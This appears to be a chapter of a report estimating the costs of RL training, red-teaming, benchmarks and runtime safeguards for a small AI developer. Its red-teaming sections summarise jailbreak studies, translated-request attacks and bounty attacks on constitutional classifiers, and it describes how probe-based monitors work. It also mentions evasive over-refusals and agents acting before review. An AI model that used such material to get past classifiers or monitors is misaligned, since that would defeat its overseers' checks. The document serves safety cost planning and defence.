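Reinforcement learning used to add little to the computation needed to train a model. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the PPO run for InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3, the model it started from.

For developers that start from an open-weight model, reinforcement learning now often takes more compute than all other training combined. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together took 327. At $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning would still cost only about $3,400. Other academic projects also have small compute budgets. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) reports about 200 GPU-hours for 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

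The share can also be small if the developer stops the run early. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 763 GPU-hours for a released run of 40 steps, compared with about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning.

At the upper end, Ettinger and colleagues report that Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3 Think for another 21 days on 224 GPUs after the first release. This used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, DeepSeek put the post-training of its reasoning model R1 at about $294,000, excluding the base model. Most of that went on R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone, which generated about 5.3 million answers during training. The invented company's GRPO run would need 1.6 million answers.

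Much of this money went toward making models more capable. DeepSeek mainly wanted better reasoning in mathematics and programming. Morrison and colleagues report that, compared with DPO, reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning, but also by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions, a skill closer to what the invented company wants.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gives a rare compute figure for safety work. The project added a training stage on safety material before fine-tuning and finished with GRPO. The full programme, on three sizes of Qwen3, took roughly 15 days on one workstation with four GPUs, or about 1,440 GPU-hours. GRPO used the most compute, while a fine-tuning run for the 4-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half. The models were small, but a university group could repeat the work without a cluster.

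### From one run to the whole bill

Failed attempts at reinforcement learning used 775 GPU-hours in *CantoneseLLM v2*, adding 46% to the compute used by the final runs of that stage. Ai2 lost at least one of the five days of its first Think run to instability. Its DPO trials should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster kept failing.

Tuning usually costs more than failed runs. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates across a wide range, searching again in the best part of that range, and then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds, because chance alone can make one model noticeably better than another. If this takes 20 runs, the company would pay $31,000 for DPO at Olmo 3's cost per run. Twenty GRPO runs at Olmo 3's pace would cost about $650,000, or 6.5% of the company's yearly budget.

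Few developers would do all of that at full size. Developing Tülu 3 took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at around 7 billion parameters before the final model. But experiments on small models can also take a lot of compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,510 GPU-hours for its DPO experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model with one dataset, more than three times as many as the final DPO run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The 2,510 hours exclude supervised fine-tuning and any jobs that crashed or were cancelled.

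Each trial also needs testing. In the same project, testing the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 410 GPU-hours, while training it took 234. Reasoning models take more compute to test because they write long answers to the test questions too. Their scores also vary between test runs. Lambert gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 for the broader knowledge test MMLU. If two learning rates give GPQA scores one point apart, the company can't tell which is better from a single test of each. Averaging four tests of each would halve the standard deviation but take four times as much compute.

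Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning was near the low end of that range. Ai2 used about 1.4 million GPU-hours on it across all the Olmo 3 models, and the final runs took 115,000 of those hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $2.8 million, much of which a developer can avoid spending by copying the recipe.

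Company accounts show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. These shares include pre-training, so they can't be used to scale up the cost of a DPO run. They are also shares of spending, and experiments probably get less computation per dollar than final runs because they leave chips idle more often.

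A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments by learning from what they publish, and so use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate took about 40% of its final training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be around 12%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes any research on those models. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, it's hard to say how much compute a follower saves.

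### Whether LoRA is good enough for reinforcement learning

If LoRA works as well as full training, the company needs only two or three chips at a time instead of two servers. There is good evidence that it does, at least for small models. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using models of 8 billion parameters and trying many learning rates for each. LoRA reached the same peak performance as full training even at rank 1, the smallest possible size of the added matrices.

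The explanation is that a model can learn very little from each answer in reinforcement learning. Every token of an example carries information in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning an answer of several thousand tokens may provide only one bit, right or wrong. One of the experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to learn. Rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million weights, which is more than enough. By the same reasoning, the company's 1.6 million answers would fall far short of an ordinary LoRA's capacity, even if each reward-model score carried a few bits.

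Most of these tests used mathematics, but the company would be training on preferences. A more directly relevant study, of human-feedback training, found that PPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model matched or slightly beat full training, according to the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). *SRPO* (2026) found a small loss: its LoRA version reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on a mathematics competition, and used between a quarter and a third of the memory.

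Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell behind full training on supervised datasets too large for the added weights to hold, and that large batches hurt its performance more. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full training does, and it should be applied to all layers, not only the attention layers that the original LoRA paper recommended. A developer that reuses its settings from full training could easily conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

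LoRA may also cause problems for a company that retrains often. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgets less than full training overall, but that it creates strong new directions in the weights which full training doesn't, and that these cause the forgetting that does occur. According to the paper, these directions are likely to accumulate when a developer fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. The company could probably avoid this by starting from the original base model each time, but it would then have to repeat the earlier stages.

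LoRA therefore solves most of the memory problem for a developer of this size, but it saves much less time because the model still has to generate all the answers.

### When tasks run to hundreds of thousands of tokens

Agent tasks make the writing far longer. An agent may read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes for hours, and all of that goes into the record of one attempt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the average attempt at about 100,000 tokens for the hardest training tasks of the time and expected half a million within a year. With 64 attempts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens, they calculated:

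500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million = $480 per task, each time the developer trains on it

They then assumed that each task would be used five times, which brings the total to $2,400 per task. The three write for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, and they conclude that developers should pay thousands of dollars for each one. Their figure of 64 attempts, taken from DeepSeek's R1, is also open to question. Thinking Machines Lab gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would cut the cost per run to $120.

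The price per token is fairly realistic for a smaller developer, even though it is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, its strongest model, and a developer training its own model wouldn't pay that price. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think cost about $10 per million tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, including idle chips. At that rate, the invented company would pay about $330 per task with 64 attempts and $80 with 16. One pass through a thousand tasks would cost it between $80,000 and $330,000, in addition to the price of the tasks. The cost could be higher if chips also sit idle while programs finish running.

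Training small models on short agent tasks is still cheap. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), training 8-billion-parameter models on agent tasks took about 288 GPU-hours per run, or $576. Testing each variation of the method cost about as much again.

Developers are looking for ways to avoid waiting for long attempts to finish. Li and colleagues' frozen critic can score an answer that has hit its length limit. When the limit cut off about half of all answers, their method took 264 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for ordinary PPO, and did slightly better on the tests. But training the critic had first taken 939 GPU-hours, so a developer would have to reuse it many times to save compute overall. They tested the method only on mathematics, with answers of a few thousand tokens.

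Researchers also disagree about how much extra reinforcement learning compute improves a model. Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a developer would need roughly 10,000 times more of it to match the improvement from letting a model write 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI thinks the charts contain too little data to support that figure, and that better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since. It also estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, partly because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones. A smaller developer that can wait a year may be able to copy a skill from an open-weight model for much less than it would cost to train that skill by reinforcement learning now.

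## Red-teaming and safety testing

After training, the invented company knows how its assistant answers ordinary questions, but not how it will respond to someone who tries to misuse it. To find out, the company has to decide which harms to test for, recruit testers, run the tests and grade the results. Then it has to fix the faults and test again.

### Deciding which harms to test

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early exercise, in which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make its models behave badly on any topic they chose. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts. The researchers saw none that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code and could write it. Anthropic staff who tried the models informally found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers'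 data.

The instructions testers receive also affect how often they succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions, rewrote them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model. It made 22,500 attempts against five open-weight models. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm led to more successes than those in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and those with definitions of harm were associated with fewer.

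The attacker in this experiment was a model, and human testers may respond differently to the wording of their instructions. A high success rate also doesn't guarantee that the attacks will reveal a wide range of faults. But rewriting instructions costs almost nothing, so a small team could give half its testers a broad brief and the other half a narrow one.

For the invented company, this step takes mostly staff time. An employee would spend two weeks listing what users might ask the assistant for and which mistakes would do the most damage, at a cost of about $12,800. The list will cover only bad answers, because checking a model for hidden goals takes a different kind of audit.

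### What human testers cost

Ganguli's team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five red-teaming conversations. Pay totaled at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per conversation. The crowdworkers rated about 35% of their conversations as successful, so each success cost about $4.40 in pay.

Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and computing brought the total cost to at least ten times what the red-teamers were paid, which would make it $600,000 or more. There were also fewer distinct ideas than attempts. About 50 people made 80% of the attempts, and some reused the same template many times, which paying per task rewarded.

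Crowdworkers can provoke a model into an insult, but it usually takes a specialist to tell whether its answer about a dangerous chemical is correct. Vendors' advertisements from 2026 show the hourly pay for specialists. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* offers $60 to $90 for general work, its *information technology (IT) analyst* offers $48 to $62 for testing in both English and Swedish, and its *Chemistry Expert (PhD)* offers $65 to $70 for doctoral-level chemists. For biosecurity, micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* offers $50 to $90 and Weekday AI's *Biosecurity Research Specialist (PhD)* offers $105. Mercor's *informatics security consultant* offers $85 to $140 for defensive security engineers.

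The rates in the next table are 1.5 times these, to allow for the vendor's share, as in the earlier estimate for comparisons. The Swedish and cyber security listings come from a Canadian job site and have no currency marked, so their rates are assumed to be in US dollars.

| Tester | Advertised hourly pay | Estimated price to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| General red-teamer | $60–90 | $90–135 |
| English and Swedish red-teamer | $48–62 | $72–93 |
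| Doctoral-level chemist | $65–70 | $98–105 |
| Biosecurity specialist | $50–105 | $75–158 |
| Cyber security engineer | $85–140 | $128–210 |

Some red-teaming requires specialists and costs more. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE* offers $65 to $158, presumably per hour, for testing models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Applicants need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in the field, practice with several language models, the ability to explain a technical risk to non-specialists and preferably a security clearance, and few people have all of these. Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) offers cyber security experts $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task for evaluating models' work and writing realistic scenarios. A developer that wants to hire its own specialist would have to match salaries like the $150,000 to $178,000 in Spectrum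 Labs' *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026).

Ganguli's crowdworkers completed at least ten conversations an hour, so the whole project took at most about 3,900 hours. At the general red-teamer's rate, those hours would now cost $350,000 to $530,000. The invented company could use far fewer hours. Ten general testers working 40 hours each would cost about $45,000 at the middle of the range. Two chemists, two biosecurity specialists and two security engineers working the same hours would add about $31,000. The company could afford the total of about $76,000, which is less than 1% of its yearly budget. Some developers also pay bounties to outsiders who break their safety classifiers.

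### The burden on testers

Red-teamers spend their working day trying to get a model to write disturbing text. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists secondary trauma, the distress from exposure to other people's suffering, among the possible harms. It also notes that platforms pay many gig workers by the task, which rewards them for reading more of this material faster.

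Ganguli's team got advice from professionals who protect content moderators. It warned testers about the content, left them free to avoid any topic, and suggested breaks and time limits. The people who later graded the conversations had less control over what they read, so the team took more care with them. It paid them at least $20 an hour instead of by the task, let them preview and skip a conversation, and kept in touch through a shared chat channel. In surveys, graders rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several wrote that they enjoyed the work.

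Those ratings come from 49 responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped. They are also weak evidence of how a biosecurity specialist would feel after months on one grim subject. Still, the measures cost little. Hourly pay may reduce the number of attempts per dollar, but it also removes the reason to fill in templates. A small company may find the social support harder to provide, because a single employee who reads all the worst outputs has no colleagues doing the same work.

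### What automated testing finds and misses

An automated red-teamer is a model that writes attacks, usually paired with a judge model that grades the replies. DeepMind (2022) proposed the approach because paying people to find faults was effective but expensive, which limited the number and variety of faults found. Automation also reduces people's exposure to harmful content.

In the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks on the same targets, automation succeeded more often. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges, each built around a protected language model. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Those who worked by hand were often about five times faster on the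 challenges they solved.

The gap is probably larger than automation alone would produce, because users chose their own method and those who can write an attacking program may be better at this. The team also labelled sessions partly by length, counting those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who lost interest after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. The team works for Dreadnode, the security company that runs the challenges.

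A second comparison, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), shows more clearly what people and AI agents each miss, though the target was a computer network and not a language model. The main AI agent struggled with graphical interfaces, so it needed hints to find a serious fault on one machine that 80% of the professionals found. The agent also found a fault on an old server that all the professionals missed because their browsers would not load its page. One version of the agent cost $59 an hour to run, and another found a similar number of faults for about a quarter of that. Even the more expensive version costs less than half the lowest price for a security engineer in the table above.

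Results also depend heavily on which automated tool a developer picks. *X-AgentRed* (2026) introduces a new tool and compares it with two others, STAC and TRACE, on four AI agents. The new tool found 192 harmful scenarios, STAC found 105, and TRACE found 27. TRACE found the fewest even though it tried more of the agents' functions than STAC did, so a tool that looks thorough may still find few harmful scenarios.

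Training an attacking model doesn't necessarily make its attacks more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from an untrained 8-billion-parameter model were slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained attackers. Many of a tool's successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, so the number of successes doesn't show how many different weaknesses it found.

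More fundamentally, automated tools search only for harms that somebody has listed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that this search cannot reveal what the list omits, and that people from outside the developer's own setting are more likely to notice omissions. He compares this to pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, and the original tests did not reveal the disparity.

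Gaikwad's own experiment used 75 harmful requests from a public English test, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 to the 375 translated requests. The test took about two hours on a laptop. A small safety classifier graded the answers and no native speaker checked them, so some of the 35 may be the result of grading or translation errors. A company with users in several languages could run the same test in an afternoon, then pay a few native speakers to review the flagged answers.

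### Grading the results

People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 1,000 attempts. Agreement between the reviewers and the original tester was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. The team also wasn't sure that its crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drugs.

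A judge model is cheaper and never gets upset, but its errors matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose the company runs 39,000 automated attempts, about as many as Ganguli's crowdworkers made, and each uses 40,000 tokens across the attacker, the assistant and the judge. At $0.89 per million tokens, the earlier estimate for an open-weight model, the attempts cost about $1,400. Suppose also that 1% of them expose a real fault, and that the judge catches all of these but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers:

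390 real faults + 1,930 false alarms = 2,320 answers to check

If an employee spends three minutes on each answer, checking them takes 116 hours and costs about $18,600. The total is about $51 per confirmed success, more than 90% of it for human time. Ganguli's crowdworkers cost $4.40 per success in pay alone, or at least $44 with engineering and computing, and they attacked models that were much easier to break. Automation is much cheaper per attempt, but not necessarily per fault. The company would save far more by making the judge more accurate than by making the attacker cheaper.

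*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six measures for evaluating an automated red-teaming tool. A buyer can learn most of what they need to know about cost from two of them, the number of distinct confirmed faults found per unit of time and the share of false alarms. The other four are the range of harms covered, how severe the faults are, whether they recur in repeated trials, and how much they differ from known faults.

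### Fixing faults and testing again

Red-teaming can also produce training data. Ganguli's interface showed testers two answers at each turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one. This gave testers twice as many chances to get a harmful answer, and gave Anthropic comparisons for training a model to score harmlessness. A developer that records its results as comparisons can use them in its next DPO run.

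A developer that retests its model after safety training should keep some of the successful attacks from the first test out of the training data. Otherwise the second test will mostly measure whether the model has memorised the answers to the first. The second test should also include harmless questions to catch needless refusals, since the models that were hardest to attack in Ganguli's study tended to give evasive answers.

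The table adds up one full cycle for the invented company, with half as many hours of human testing in the second round.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Planning, one employee for two weeks | $12,800 |
| General testers, 400 hours | $45,000 |
| Specialists, 240 hours | $31,000 |
| Automated attempts | $1,400 |
| Checking flagged answers | $18,600 |
| One more DPO run | $1,550 |
| Second round of human testing | $38,000 |
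| Total | about $148,000 |

This is about 1.5% of the yearly budget, and most of it would recur with every major release. A university group could cut it to a few thousand dollars by relying on automated attempts and its own members' time, but without the specialists it would be unable to judge the most dangerous answers.

### What benchmarks cost

Routine evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks made of short-answer questions are cheap to run, but agent benchmarks cost far more because each task takes many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an analysis published on Hugging Face in April 2026, collects prices for one complete run.

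| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31–180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–1,610 |
| GAIA | Mixed assistant tasks | $7.80–2,829 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Most of the variation in cost comes from the price of the model's tokens and from the scaffold, the program around the model that lets it use tools and decides how many steps it takes. Higher spending often doesn't improve results. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, a $2,828 run scored 28.5% and a $1,686 run scored 57.6%.

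These benchmarks mainly measure skill, but a safety test of an agent has the same cost structure. The invented company would probably pay less than the top prices because it would run its own model on rented chips instead of paying a leading developer's rates. It can also use a few tasks to find the better scaffold before paying for a full run.

Single runs are unreliable because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 running nine models once each on nine benchmarks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Averaging eight runs would reduce the random error in a score to a little over a third of what it is with one run.

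Repeated runs also measure an agent's consistency, which an average success rate does not show. The analysis cites a customer service test on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had an independent 60% chance of success on each run, the agent would have passed all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others, and a developer needs repeated runs to tell which are which.

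Rare harmful behaviour takes even more attempts to detect. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of attempts at a task, eight attempts will miss it 92% of the time. The company needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, this would cost about $550 per scenario, or $55,000 for a hundred scenarios.

Researchers have found good ways to reduce the number of questions in tests with short answers. One project cut a 14,000-question benchmark to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For agent benchmarks, the best reported method drops tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail, which saves only half to about 70% of the cost. These methods preserve the ranking of models but are much less suitable for finding rare faults, which may occur only in the tasks they drop.

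### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some developers want to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Test questions can show whether the model's answers are correct, but not whether a beginner could use them in a laboratory. The most direct way to find out is to run an experiment with people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain.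 A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The team needed a secure biology laboratory, an ethics board's approval, safety training for every participant and a way to keep assessors from knowing who was in which group. It used versions of the commercial models without safety classifiers, which an unknown start-up would struggle to get. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio provided outside funding.

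Participants' pay alone would strain a small company. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. *Synthetic Biology Associate*, a 2026 advertisement for a part-time AI and biosecurity research job in the same city, offers $30 an hour. At that rate, their pay would total about $680,000, almost 7% of the company's yearly budget, before paying for the laboratory or any staff. The advertised job requires laboratory experience, so novices might accept less.

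Even with 153 participants, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because fewer of the internet group finished the core tasks than the 19% Hong and colleagues had expected. By a rough calculation, reaching the usual target of 80% would take nearly four times as many participants, whose pay would total about $2.5 million.

The results also go out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out the following February. The invented company can't use the result to show that a new model is safe. It can instead pay a few specialists to question its assistant and compare the answers with those of the open-weight model the assistant was built from, which anyone can already download. If the company's training hasn't added dangerous knowledge or weakened refusals, the assistant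 probably adds little to the existing risk.

### Free tests and government testers

A small developer can get many of its tests for free. *A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal* introduced HarmBench in 2024. HarmBench supplies harmful requests and a standard way to grade the replies. Gaikwad used it for his laptop experiment and published his code. Anthropic released the red-teaming attempts by Ganguli's crowdworkers. A shared repository called Every Eval Ever collects benchmark results, so a developer may be able to look up a base model's scores instead of paying to run the benchmarks.

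Free safety tests are public, so a model may have trained on the questions, directly or through a teacher model, and score well without being safer. The tests also reflect the harms their authors had in mind. They are most useful for detecting whether a model has become less safe between versions.

Governments pay for some testing too. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the American centre has examined DeepSeek's models. They appear to choose models that are unusually capable or strategically important, so they would probably not test a 32-billion-parameter assistant from a 30-person company. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out that safety institutes also have limited budgets for expensive agent tests. The company is more likely to benefit from what the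 institutes give away, such as the British institute's Inspect software for running evaluations.

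## Safeguards in operation, interpretability and alignment audits

The invented company finds some of its assistant's faults by testing it before release. After release, users will send it requests that nobody tested, so the company needs safeguards that work while the assistant is running. It may also want to look for faults inside the model, or have another model search for them.

Whether a smaller developer can afford these methods depends largely on whether the cost grows with traffic or model size. Some also require rare specialists or access to unreleased models, which a small developer may be unable to get at any price.

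### Training a classifier from written rules

The best-documented safety classifiers are those that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team wrote rules listing what the model may and may not discuss, which allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A model then wrote many requests and replies for each category. The team translated and reworded these examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It also added harmless requests to limit needless refusals.

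The team fine-tuned two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

The invented company could follow the same steps cheaply. Generating 200,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each with an open-weight model costs about $180 at $0.89 per million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter classifier on them takes about 7 GPU-hours if the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. Two weeks of an employee's time on the rules costs $12,800. Harmful examples are harder to get because most models available to a small developer will refuse many requests to write them. Sharma's team used an internal model without safety training, but the company could use published collections of harmful exchanges instead.

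Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals could be chance in a sample of 5,000.

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

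In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the request and the reply together, because a reply can look harmless on its own. The single classifier used about 50% more compute than the original pair.

They then added a cheaper classifier, about a third of the size, to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic. Compared with using a large classifier on everything, this costs:

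1/3 + (1/10 × 1) = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so most of the remaining savings had to come from the first stage. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

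| Design | Cost relative to the single large classifier | Added to the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 1/1.5 | 24% |
| Single large classifier | 1 | about 36% (estimate) |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 1/5.4 | about 7% (estimate) |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1/40 | about 1% |

The estimates are rough because the designs protected different versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4 traffic, and says the final system refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A classifier of a given size would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller assistant.

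Google has taken a similar approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades back to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick first check rejected most candidates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash and does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These figures are hard to reconcile, because running Flash on 8% of average traffic would by itself cost about a twelfth as much as running it on everything. Either the exchanges passed on are unusually short or the figures come from different tests, but the saving is large in both cases.

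The company can train a probe because it runs its own model and can read the activations. A start-up that uses a closed model through an API can't read them, so it has to pay for a separate classifier.

### What it cost to test the classifiers

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of the first system. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

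Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of testing by all participants. The same hours would have cost $333,000 to $500,000 at the $90 to $135 an hour estimated earlier for general red-teamers.

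A bounty is cheap because most participants earn nothing. The invented company could afford a $55,000 bounty, about half a per cent of its yearly budget, but it would be unlikely to get 339 people to spend a week on an assistant they had never heard of, so it would probably have to pay testers by the hour. At hourly rates, the 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's final system would cost $153,000 to $230,000.

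Even that much testing leaves doubt about how much the system improved. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first design, and Anthropic reports one in 198,000 queries to the last. If the last design were no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the second test, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two tests also used somewhat different questions and rewards. The reduction in cost is therefore better established than the improvement in security.

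### Free classifiers

A developer can also download a classifier. Meta's Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and sorts messages into fixed categories of harm. Google's ShieldGemma ranges from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whose smallest version has 0.6 billion, was built for 119 languages and has a version that checks replies as the assistant writes them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's written policy as input and reasons about whether a message breaks it. The developer could change the policy without retraining the model, but would pay for the compute used to reason about every message.

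An 8-billion-parameter classifier needs a quarter as many operations per token as the company's 32-billion-parameter assistant. At the chip speeds used earlier (40% of the maximum for reading text and 7% for writing it), the classifier adds only about 4% to the cost. The company could reduce this by using a 1-billion-parameter classifier, or a probe, as a first stage.

These free classifiers cover broad categories such as hate speech, sexual content and violence. A company that mainly worries about ordinary abuse can probably use one with little change, after testing it on its own users' messages. A general classifier may not resist determined attackers as well as one that Anthropic trained for a single danger and tested for thousands of hours.

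### Staff to review what the classifier flags

For a small developer, the people who review flagged messages can easily cost more than the classifier. Suppose its assistant handles a million exchanges a month, each 1,000 tokens long. At $0.89 per million tokens, running the assistant costs $890 a month, so even a classifier with a 23.7% overhead adds only about $210.

If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of the exchanges, employees have 500 false alarms to check each month. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours and costs about $4,000. At 0.38%, the 3,800 false alarms take 190 hours and cost about $30,000 a month, or more than $360,000 a year. As with red-teaming, reducing false alarms would save the company far more than using a cheaper classifier. The company could also check only a sample, or pay a vendor's generalists about $47 an hour to look at the messages first.

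The cost also depends on how quickly someone has to respond. If the classifier blocks a dangerous reply automatically, an employee can look at it the next working day. Having someone on duty at all hours would take about five people and cost around $1.7 million a year, or 17% of the budget.

Agents make delayed review more dangerous, because they can delete files or send messages before anyone reads the log. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI calls the compute cost significant. A smaller developer can limit the risk by giving its agents fewer permissions and requiring user approval for actions that are hard to undo.

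### Teaching the model to reason over a policy

A developer can also train the assistant itself to apply written rules. OpenAI introduced this method, called deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models in December 2024. A model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and writes an answer. A judge model that also has the policy removes poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policy scored the answers.

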